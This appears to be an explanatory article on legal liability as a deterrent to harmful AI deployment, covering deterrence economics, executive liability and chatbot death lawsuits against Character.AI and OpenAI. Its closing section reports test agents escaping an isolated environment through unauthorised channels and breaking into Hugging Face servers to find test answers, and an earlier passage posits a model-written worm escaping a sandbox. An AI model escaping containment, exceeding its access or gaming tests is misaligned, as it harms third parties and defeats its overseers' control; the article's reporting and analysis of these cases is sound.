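# Liability for corporate executives and developers as a deterrent to harmful AI deployment

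## How legal liability is meant to deter, and whom it can reach

Legal liability is the obligation to pay for a harm one has caused, or to be punished for it. It compensates victims, and it can also deter harm by giving companies and individuals who expect to be held liable a reason to be careful. In artificial intelligence (AI), the possible defendants are the companies that train AI models, the businesses that build products on those models, and the individuals inside them who approve a release or overrule a warning. By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Economists and lawyers long ago began studying, in other industries, whether such lawsuits make companies more careful and whether it would help to put executives and engineers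 at personal risk too. Much of their theory dates from the 1980s and 1990s and uses oil spills and chemical plants as its standard examples.

### Damages, penalties and punishment

What a defendant can lose depends on who brings the case. An injured person can sue over a tort, or civil wrong, for damages that normally match the loss. The claimant has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. American courts sometimes add punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish and deter. A civil penalty goes to the state, and a regulator can often collect one without identifying a victim. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, regulators can fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions. Criminal punishment requires a prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring a fine or, for an individual, prison.

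A company cannot be imprisoned, so some economists doubt that convicting one achieves anything that a large enough civil judgment would not. Kraakman (1998) surveyed the economic literature in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* and judged the case for distinguishing corporate criminal liability from civil liability to be weak. *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2000) sets out the contrary view that a conviction expresses a community's condemnation and a civil judgment cannot. That is more an argument about what wrongdoers deserve than about deterrence. The difference between criminal and civil liability is much clearer for individuals, because an employer can pay a manager's damages but cannot serve the manager's prison sentence.

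Courts also distinguish defendants by how badly they behaved. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose researchers prompt a new model to write a sophisticated computer worm while testing its abilities. The worm escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company was negligent if reasonable precautions would have contained the worm, and a departure from the industry's usual safety practice would be strong evidence of negligence.

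Recklessness is worse because it means going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. The researchers would be reckless if they had known about the weakness and run the test anyway. Strict liability requires no fault. The company would pay even if it had built the best possible containment, just as a firm that stores explosives in a populated area pays for an explosion. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law he does not expect American courts to hold AI makers to this standard as long as judges consider the technology beneficial to society.

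### The arithmetic of deterrence

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for how much care is reasonable, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with no attendant aboard. Under the Hand formula, an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Economists usually refine the formula because few precautions remove a risk entirely. They compare the cost of a precaution with the reduction in expected harm, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.

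Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $4 billion harm from 3% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $120 million to $40 million. The safeguard therefore prevents $80 million in expected harm for $50 million, and society is better off with it. A company that must pay for every such harm will reach the same conclusion on its own.

If the company instead expects a court to hold it liable only half the time, the safeguard still costs $50 million but saves the company only $40 million in expected payments, so the company skips it. Whenever the chance of having to pay is below 62.5%, the safeguard loses the company money, however much it benefits everyone else. Doubling the damages to $8 billion restores the incentive, because it brings the expected saving back to $80 million. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives the general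 rule that damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the company has to pay, which assumes that the company has enough money to pay them, in this case $8 billion.

A one-in-two chance of escaping liability is plausible for AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, or whose system it was. A victim who does learn this must still trace the loss back through the model's behaviour to the developer's choices, often with several other companies in between.

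All of this assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a company that installs the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, even if the harm still happens. Without the safeguard, it faces the whole $120 million of expected harm, or $60 million if it expects to lose in court half the time. Even $60 million is more than the safeguard's $50 million cost, so the company that skipped the safeguard under strict liability now buys it. Polinsky and Shavell rely on this all-or-nothing liability when they recommend negligence as the standard for punishing employees.

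The jump appears only if the court knows which safeguard was adequate, and norms of reasonable practice in AI safety are still forming. If judges also excuse defendants for harm that the safeguard would not have prevented, the saving drops back to $40 million and the company does not adopt the safeguard. Even when negligence law works, victims bear the $40 million of expected harm that remains after the safeguard. The company doesn't have to cover that harm in its prices, so it sells more of a risky product than it would if it had to pay.

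Liability also has to fall on the party whose care matters most. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a developer who can spend money on a system's accuracy and a professional user, such as an architect or a doctor, who can spend effort checking its output. The user cannot see how much the developer has invested, so only the prospect of liability moves the developer to invest. But a user who can shift liability to the developer has less reason to check. The paper concludes that user liability can be the better rule only if it induces checking, and that developer liability becomes more attractive once the technology is accurate enough to use without checks. This result is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it explains why a proposal to impose liability needs to specify who would bear it.

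### How a company answers for its staff

A company acts only through people, so the law needs a rule for attributing an employee's conduct to the company. The American rule is vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), under which an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. It covers crimes as well as torts and extends to low-level employees. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, point out that a company can be liable for crimes by salesmen, clerical workers and truck drivers, even when they disobeyed express instructions. The employee must have intended to benefit the firm, but courts readily find this requirement met.

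The usual defence of the rule is that employees may be unable to pay for all the harm they cause. Someone who can do $10 million of damage but has only a house to lose has little reason to fear liability for the last $9 million, and an employer that owes nothing has no reason to urge care. Kraakman adds that an outsider may find it extremely costly to work out which of a firm's many employees caused a harm, even when one of them clearly did, a point that fits software development rather well. The firm is better placed to find out, and if it cannot, it can still improve its training or screening.

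English law has a similar rule for torts but long had a much narrower one for most serious crimes. Under the identification doctrine, a company commits a crime only through people senior enough to count as its "directing mind". The leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), concerned a misleading price in a Tesco shop. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager was not part of the company's directing mind, so his conduct did not count as Tesco's. Critics have complained ever since that the doctrine favours large companies, where the people who make daily decisions rank far below the board.

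Parliament widened the test for corporate criminal liability in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since December 2023, a company has been guilty of fraud, bribery or another listed economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced by the government in February 2025, contained a clause to extend this test to all crimes. The 2023 Act also created an offence of failure to prevent fraud, which a large organisation commits if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this.

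Strict vicarious liability can discourage companies from monitoring their staff, a side effect that Jennifer Arlen identified in 1994 and Kraakman recounts. Monitoring prevents some misconduct but also produces evidence against the company. In the earlier example of a $4 billion harm, a monitoring programme might lower the probability of harm from 3% to 2%, while its records raise the chance of a finding of liability from 50% to 90%. Expected harm would fall by $40 million, but the company's expected payments would rise from $60 million to $72 million, even before the cost of the programme. A company that considers only its liability would therefore choose not to monitor.

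Arlen and Kraakman favour what they call a composite regime, in which the law sets high penalties and reduces them for firms that monitor, investigate and report. Even a firm that does all three still pays the harm divided by the probability of detection. American sentencing guidelines for companies have worked roughly this way since 1991, although Arlen and Kraakman thought the discounts badly designed. AI is a close parallel, because a developer's test results and internal warnings are the best means of preventing harm but also the first documents a claimant's lawyer will ask for.

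### Why the people who decide may not feel it

When a court rules against a company, the company pays, and an executive who rejected a safeguard may lose very little because of several features of company law and business practice.

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, whatever the company owes. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay, but *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) compared this to lightning, calling it "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Directors and officers also do not owe the company's debts merely because they hold office. Those debts affect them mainly through their shares in the company and their pay.

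If the executive who decides on the $50 million safeguard holds 1% of the shares, the executive's part of the cost is $500,000. The executive's part of the saving is $800,000 if the company always pays for its harms, so both the executive and the company gain from the safeguard. But if the executive has an even chance of selling the shares and leaving before the harm comes to light, the expected saving drops to $400,000, which is less than the cost. The chance of leaving early weakens the executive's incentive just as the chance of escaping judgment weakens the company's. Pay tied to growth can weaken the executive's incentive further. If the safeguard delays a launch and costs the executive a $1 million bonus, even an executive who never intends to leave will prefer to do without it.

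Slow litigation helps anyone who plans to leave the company, since years or even decades can pass between the filing of a tort claim and a final judgment. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge in a footnote that managers of publicly held firms bear much of the cost of prevention but do not directly bear the firm's liability. They still expect these managers to give profits considerable weight. They are probably right, but concern for profits deters less when the profits come this year and the lawsuit comes ten years later.

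Indemnification and insurance can also protect managers who are sued. Indemnification is a company's promise to pay its officers' legal costs and liabilities. Directors' and officers' insurance covers much of what the company cannot pay or is not allowed to pay. In an American law article, Pillai and a co-author found that executives are better protected than senior government officials, who have qualified immunity from suit, because the executives' immunity is in effect absolute.

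Directors who harm their own company through a bad decision are also hard to hold liable. Under the American business judgment rule, courts don't review the substance of a decision if managers informed themselves properly before making it, which is why Engert and Goldluecke call personal liability "only a remote threat." German law is much stricter as written. Managers are liable for simple negligence, without any upper limit, and must prove that they were diligent. But Wagner, in *Officers' and Directors' Liability Under German Law*, calls the regime a Potemkin village because comprehensive insurance and systematic under-enforcement remove most of its effect. The severity of a rule on personal liability is therefore a poor guide to how much managers expect to pay.

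### Adding personal liability: the case for and against

If a company's liability does not reach the people who make its decisions, the state can punish those people directly. The need for this is less obvious to economists than to the public, because a company that pays for the harm it causes already has a reason to want careful employees, and it can dismiss careless ones or dock their pay.

Polinsky and Shavell argue that the company's own sanctions may be too weak to make employees take care. In their example, an accident would do $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care, which costs the employee $2,000 in effort. Taking care is worthwhile because it avoids $15,000 of expected harm. The firm's harshest sanction is to withhold a year's wage of about $32,000. But taking care lowers the employee's chance of losing that wage by only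 three percentage points, which is worth about $970, less than half the cost of the effort. The employee therefore stays careless even though the firm is liable for all the harm.

Now the state adds a fine of $100,000. The same three percentage points are then worth about $4,000 to the employee, who takes care. The firm has to pay a higher wage to make up for the risk of the fine, but its cost per unit of output still falls from $50,000 to $38,000, so firms in this model want the state to fine their staff. Raising the firm's own damages above the harm would achieve little in the basic model, because the firm is already doing all it can. The authors grant, however, that a firm might respond to heavier damages by monitoring more closely or by paying wages that people fear to lose. If the employee could not pay a large enough fine, they accept prison as a further threat, provided that its cost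 to society is low enough.

The argument depends on the gap between an employee's assets and the harm the employee can cause. In 1993 Polinsky and Shavell thought it unlikely that even a chief executive would have several million dollars, except perhaps in a very large corporation. That does not describe a technology founder whose stake is worth billions. But the founder's fortune may consist mostly of shares in the company that is paying the damages, and the gap is as wide as ever for engineers and middle managers.

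Kraakman gave personal liability a narrower role in two 1984 articles, which he summarises in a later survey. He observed that well-capitalised firms invariably shield their managers through insurance and indemnification, so suing a manager is mostly an indirect way of suing the firm. Personal liability matters where the firm has too little money to pay, or where the law forbids it to indemnify. In those cases it can turn managers, outside directors and accountants into gatekeepers, who can stop misconduct by refusing to take part in it. A safety officer whose signature a company needed before releasing a model would be such a gatekeeper.

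Arlen and Kraakman argue that individual liability is not enough by itself because wrongdoers often cannot pay, catching them is expensive for the state, and people do not always respond rationally to a remote threat. Incentives aimed at individual managers may still be a useful supplement when those managers serve shareholders badly. The clearest case, which Arlen and William Carney described in 1992, is a firm close to bankruptcy whose top managers mislead investors to save their jobs. Damages against the firm would do little to deter these managers.

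Scholars disagree about whether a company should owe less when its employees are also fined. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the company's liability by the amount of the employee's fine, so that together they pay exactly the cost of the harm. Otherwise the firm pays twice, once in damages and once in higher wages to compensate employees for the risk of being fined, and its prices rise too far. Arlen and Kraakman accept this for accidents but reject it for intentional wrongs, because a firm does not compensate staff for the risk of punishment for crimes it never wanted. A hasty release of an AI system will usually look more like an accident, while lying to a regulator about its test results will look more like an intentional wrong.

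The standard objection to personal liability is that it makes people too cautious. An executive who faces ruin or prison may spend $200 million of the shareholders' money to avoid $80 million of expected harm, or may refuse to release a system whose benefits would have gone to other people. Polinsky and Shavell attribute part of the danger to legal error, because employees who fear that a court will wrongly find them negligent take more care than they should or avoid worthwhile activities altogether. Bruce Chapman argued in 1996 that leaving liability with the company protects it from this over-compliance.

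People notice their exposure to liability. The American market for directors' insurance tightened sharply from late 1984, and Romano (1989), in *What Went Wrong With Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance?*, recounts reports of directors resigning because their companies had lost cover. These reports do not show whether the directors who stayed became more careful, or whether the careful ones were the first to leave.

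Although insurance would relieve the fear of liability, Polinsky and Shavell would allow both insurance and indemnification as long as the firm's and employee's liabilities together equal the harm. The parties would then bear the full cost of any carelessness that insurance encouraged, so they would buy it only if the relief was worth more to them. This reasoning does not extend to a company that expects to escape judgment half the time, because its expected liability falls short of the harm.

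Scapegoating gets less attention in this literature than it deserves, even though the literature already contains the points that support the objection. Teamwork makes it hard to tell who is responsible, and employees can hide what they did. Senior people are usually better at keeping their role out of the record than the junior people who carry out their decisions. If a company gets a lighter penalty for reporting culpable staff, it also has a reason to find some, and to look for them below board level. After a supertanker spill, for example, it is easier to identify the captain than the people who set the captain's schedule. If punishment regularly falls on the people most directly involved in an accident, the threat does little to deter those who set budgets and launch dates.

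### Liability or regulation

Liability makes those responsible for harm pay for it afterward, while regulation prescribes precautions in advance and can punish a breach before anyone is harmed. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two on four grounds. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than officials do, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for the harm it might do, or would probably never be sued for it, because the threat of damages is then too weak. The fourth ground is administrative cost, which tends to be lower for liability because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong.

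Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, score high on the first three factors. They know far more about their systems than any agency does. They could also cause harms larger than the company's value, and many of those harms would be spread over people who would never sue. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) showed that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right level of care, because regulators lack information and some defendants escape payment, and that using both is generally better.

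van der Merwe and colleagues reach much the same position for AI. Forced to choose, they would take regulation. But they see tort law as a stopgap until regulation exists and as a useful supplement afterwards, partly because an industry finds it harder to capture many courts in many states than one agency. The two also interact. Courts treat the breach of a safety rule as powerful evidence of negligence, so a published rule raises the odds that a careless company will lose. If a rule lifts a company's own estimate of those odds from 50% to 65%, the $50 million safeguard saves it $52 million, and the company has reason to buy it without any increase in damages.

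## Chatbot deaths: lawsuits that name founders and chief executives

Since 2024, American families have sued AI companies over suicides and killings that followed long conversations with chatbots, and some have also sued the companies' founders or chief executives. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and its two founders over the death of her son. The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and in June 2026 the state of Florida also sued both. The three cases test whether the people who decide when to release a chatbot can be held personally liable.

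### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed LaMDA, a language model trained for open-ended conversation, as engineers at Google. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) describes Garcia's allegations about them. The two men wanted to release LaMDA in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to form Character Technologies and about a year later launched Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. In August 2024 Google rehired both men as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

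Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using the app in April 2023. He came to believe he was in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*, left his basketball team, and spent more and more time alone. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after the character asked him to come home to her.

Garcia sued in October 2024. Her claims included negligence, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. She alleged that the founders had personally coded and designed much of the model, directed the staff, and formed the company to get around Google's safety rules. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) said that Shazeer had boasted on podcasts that the platform was meant to "replace your mom".

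The founders replied that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them because they did not live there. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction did not cover them and argued instead that the company was their alter ego. To succeed, she had to show that they controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this injured her. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the allegations could "conceivably" support this theory. She let Garcia gather evidence on it and allowed the founders to renew their objection after 90 days.

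The judge had not decided whether the founders' personal involvement in the product made them subject to the court's jurisdiction, although Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's case, said that it did. The founders had also argued that Garcia never alleged they took part in or directed any negligence, and the judge left that point open in a footnote. Shazeer renewed his objection, and he and De Freitas raised a similar one in a Texas suit, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025). In January 2026 the parties to Garcia's case agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered what the founders had done.

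### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in a San Francisco court that August. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and offered to write a note for him. They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave one. Their claims include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

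The Raines allege that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, the model Adam used, so that OpenAI could launch it a day before a Google event in May 2024. They also sued unnamed employees who helped decide to release it. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules for conversations about suicide, which raised the accusation from carelessness to intentional misconduct.

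OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Its terms prohibited minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had evaded its safeguards, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it. When Florida drew on the Raines' case in June 2026, it could cite only their allegations, not a court finding.

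Because Altman lives in California, the Raines avoided the jurisdiction dispute that took up much of Garcia's case against the founders. A family that wants to hold a technology executive personally liable is better off suing where the executive lives.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts. Four allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices under Florida's consumer protection statute, including the collection of young children's data without parental consent. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Altman is a defendant on every count except fraudulent misrepresentation, which rests on OpenAI's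 own advertising.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Uthmeier alleges that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT how many victims would bring national attention and when the student union was busiest, and that ChatGPT answered. The state also relies on Adam Raine's death and on the killing of two graduate students at the University of South Florida in 2026. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying of the Florida State shooting that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime."

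The parties spent the first months disputing which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July on the grounds that the count on children's data depended on federal law. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that Altman reserved the right to argue that no court in Florida has jurisdiction over him. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

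On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Press coverage in late October mentioned the request but no ruling.

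Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution also opened a criminal investigation in the spring of 2026, after prosecutors read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. American law attributes an employee's crime to the employer, but prosecutors would have difficulty using that rule here because no OpenAI employee took part in those conversations or is likely to have known of them. In September Uthmeier called for a new law to punish companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). That suggests he is not confident that the present law is enough.

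### Is a chatbot a defective product?

All three suits rely on product liability, a form of strict liability in which the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

Florida pleads defective design in three ways. It alleges that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, because nobody expects a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm; that its dangers outweighed its benefits; and that OpenAI could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. The last argument needs more detail than the state has given. The state proposes a chatbot without "the harm-causing features", which hardly specifies a design. It also says OpenAI should have listened to its own scientists and tested more, but that concerns how the company is run, not how the product is designed. A requirement to link every minor's account to a parent's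 would be a much better example of an alternative design.

Failure to warn is a separate claim, and even a product made as safe as possible can need a warning. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. Character Technologies objected that she had not shown any habit of reading warnings or restricting his use of technology, but the judge did not require her to allege such a habit.

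These product liability claims fail at the start if a chatbot is a service or a collection of ideas, because American courts do not generally treat words and images as products. Earlier courts had rejected product claims over video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* for this reason. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's complaints concerned the app's design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not where they concerned the ideas the characters expressed. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its design consists largely of tendencies to say one thing rather than another.

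Victims of the Florida State shooting and their families have also sued OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT is not a product, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss amended versions of the suits, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

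### Causation when someone else did the final act

A claimant has to prove that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's fault. Suppose that, among teenagers with a certain history, 4 in 100,000 would die by suicide without a chatbot's dangerous feature and 7 in 100,000 die with it. The feature causes three of every seven deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 43%. That is below the civil standard of more likely than not, so on these figures alone every family would lose and the company would pay nothing for the deaths it caused. The feature would have to more than double the risk before statistics alone could prove causation.

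Families therefore depend on evidence about the individual, and chatbots provide an unusual amount of it. A complete record of the conversations can show whether a user was wavering and how the system responded. It can also help the defence, as when OpenAI counted more than 100 referrals to help.

A plaintiff must also show that the harm was a foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the deceased's own act and held nobody else liable unless they had custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia could not show custody. Judge Conway relied instead on a Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. She found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that the defendants knew of the risk before they released the app.

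A killing by a user is harder to attribute to the company, because the victims never used the product and the killer is an adult who intended the result. An intentional crime does not automatically relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock may be liable for a burglary. But OpenAI argues that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information. This defence is strong if ChatGPT gave only a building's opening hours, and weaker if it kept helping a user who had already revealed violent intentions.

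Uthmeier's consumer protection counts avoid much of this difficulty because the state can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation without proving who caused a particular death. In New Mexico, a jury found 75,000 violations by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation. The same number of violations at Florida's maximum would come to $750 million.

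### Free speech and platform immunity

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's entire suit because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She reasoned that speech expresses something and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do so.

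In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE, a group that campaigns for free speech, criticised her analysis as cursory. It has a point, because people read a chatbot's answers for information and ideas, much as they read a book whose author they know nothing about. Yet even if the output is speech, a duty to check a user's age regulates how a company supplies that output more than its content. OpenAI has also raised free speech against the Florida State claims, and *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports one widow's reply that free speech does not protect the company's conduct.

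The other possible defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. It suits a forum better than a chatbot, because a chatbot's answers are written by the company's own model. A company might invoke it for user-created characters, but Garcia alleged that even these relied mainly on Character.AI's programming and training data. Judge Conway's ruling did not address Section 230.

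Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the decision to encourage more suits but thought that early victories might give claimants false hope. A company must pay to defend even a claim that eventually fails, so uncertain law deters companies to some extent, although it may discourage harmless products as well as dangerous ones.

### When an executive is personally liable

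Under the personal participation rule, officers are liable for torts they directed, authorised or took part in, even if they were acting for the company. A claimant who relies on this rule does not have to show that the company was a sham, as Garcia tried to, because the rule does not disregard the company's separate legal existence.

The leading Californian case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). A woman whose flat had been burgled put up outdoor lights, and the directors of her residents' association ordered her to remove them. An intruder then attacked her in the dark. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally for negligence, even though a criminal had carried out the attack. It held that directors can be liable if they specifically authorised the harmful conduct, or if they knew or should have known of a hazard under their control and carelessly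 failed to act. They must also have acted less prudently than an ordinary person with the same knowledge would have.

Much of what Florida alleges against Altman would not meet this test. The state says that he "generally controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the unlawful conduct, which describes almost any chief executive. It also devotes many pages to his honesty, including complaints from colleagues at two earlier employers. Those might hurt him with a jury, but they do not connect him to a particular injury. A more serious claim is that OpenAI promised its long-term safety team 20% of its computing power and delivered 1% or 2%. But that team studied how advanced AI might escape human control, so its lack of computing power has no clear link to a teenager's death.

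According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, OpenAI replaced months of testing with a single week before launching GPT-4o, and Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. If he did, he made the decision himself, after a warning, about the model that Adam Raine later used. Ordering an early release or cutting a safety test is clearly participation. However, the evidence in the complaint is weaker than the accusation. The complaint quotes an employee who said the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, but the employee did not mention Altman.

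Even if the Raines proved that Altman overruled the testers, it would remain unclear whether more testing would have saved anyone. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness that longer tests might have exposed. But Adam died 11 months after the launch, so the company had plenty of time to find and fix the problem. The second route in *Frances T.*, failure to act on a known hazard, may therefore fit the facts better than a claim based on the rushed release. The Raines would then need to show what Altman knew during those months, and a warning addressed to him would be stronger evidence than general remarks about the dangers of AI.

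Shazeer and De Freitas would have been easier to connect to their product, since Garcia alleged that they wrote much of the code. Writing code counts as participating in making the product, but it is careless only if the programmer could foresee the danger. Google's earlier refusal to release LaMDA would have helped Garcia show that Shazeer and De Freitas could foresee it.

The social media litigation against Meta shows that general allegations may not be enough to hold an executive personally liable. Hundreds of families sued the company in a federal court in California, and some also sued its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accusing him of concealing the risks to children. In April 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument that he personally owed users a duty to disclose what he knew. In November she dismissed the remaining claim that he was liable as an officer for Meta's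 concealment, because control of a company is not sufficient and the families had not shown enough personal involvement. The claims against Meta continued.

Altman's position is worse than Zuckerberg's in one respect. The Raines accuse him of a specific decision to release a dangerous product, whereas the claims against Zuckerberg concerned what he had failed to tell people. If the Raines cannot prove that Altman overruled the testers, most of that difference disappears.

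Florida's courts may also lack jurisdiction over Altman, because he made his decisions in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), Florida's Supreme Court held that the state's courts had no jurisdiction over the head of a convenience store chain who had acted for his company from outside the state. Florida courts recognise an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct, so Uthmeier has good reason to accuse Altman of more than negligence.

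### What the companies changed, and why

Both companies introduced protections for minors soon after families sued them. Some of the changes coincided with new legislation or official inquiries as well.

| Date | Change | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Character.AI stops rating its app as suitable for 12-year-olds | Google deal; Garcia has not yet sued |
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces new limits on content for minors and warnings about time spent | Garcia sues |
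| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls | Families in Texas sue |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines had sued in August; federal regulators and a Senate committee are investigating chatbots |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November | California enacts a law on companion chatbots; senators propose a national ban for minors |

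The lawsuits probably explain the timing of OpenAI's parental controls. The company announced plans for them on the day the Raines sued, before the regulators sent their questions and the Senate held its hearing. But the suit was also front-page news, and a company worried about its reputation would have done the same. The controls were fairly modest, since a parent receives nothing unless the teenager's account is linked to the parent's.

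Pending laws better explain Character.AI's decision to exclude minors from open-ended chat, by far the largest of these changes. The decision came a year after Garcia sued and five months after she won the right to continue her suit, but only about two weeks after California's law and a day after the senators' proposal. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It may also have wanted to limit future damages, though a company facing several lawsuits would be unlikely to say so.

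None of this is evidence that personal liability made anyone more careful. When Shazeer and De Freitas released Character.AI in 2022, no family had sued a chatbot's maker over a death. They returned to Google two months before Garcia sued, so other people made all the later changes at Character.AI. Altman was a defendant when OpenAI introduced parental controls, but so was the company, which would have had strong reason to act even if he had not been sued.

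### Who would pay if Altman lost

OpenAI would probably pay most of any compensation. Its main companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law allows a company to indemnify an officer who acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving its interests. An executive who brought forward a launch to beat a competitor could usually meet that test, even if a jury found him negligent. Directors' insurance would help less than usual, because it commonly excludes claims for death and injury.

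Altman would be more exposed to punitive damages, which the state has reserved the right to seek. California and Florida both forbid insurers to cover punitive damages for a person's own misconduct, and Altman could also lose the company's indemnity if he were found to have knowingly deceived the public. Without such an award or finding, the suit against him is mostly another way of suing OpenAI, as Kraakman would expect. But because he is a party, he will find it much harder to avoid questioning under oath about who decided to shorten the tests.

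## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face: harm done by an AI agent, not an employee

In the chatbot cases, a person always performed the last act, whether a suicide or a shooting. AI agents are AI systems that act through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and no human told them to do it. If an OpenAI employee had done the same for the company's benefit, prosecutors could have charged both the employee and OpenAI. American criminal law has no equivalent rule for software, and the states that wanted to act against OpenAI have mostly turned to consumer protection law.

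### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It reduced the safeguards that keep its public products from attempting this and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. However, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet, and compromised some of the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The model most responsible was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

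About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. They accessed five customer datasets but did no other damage to anything customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests until days later.

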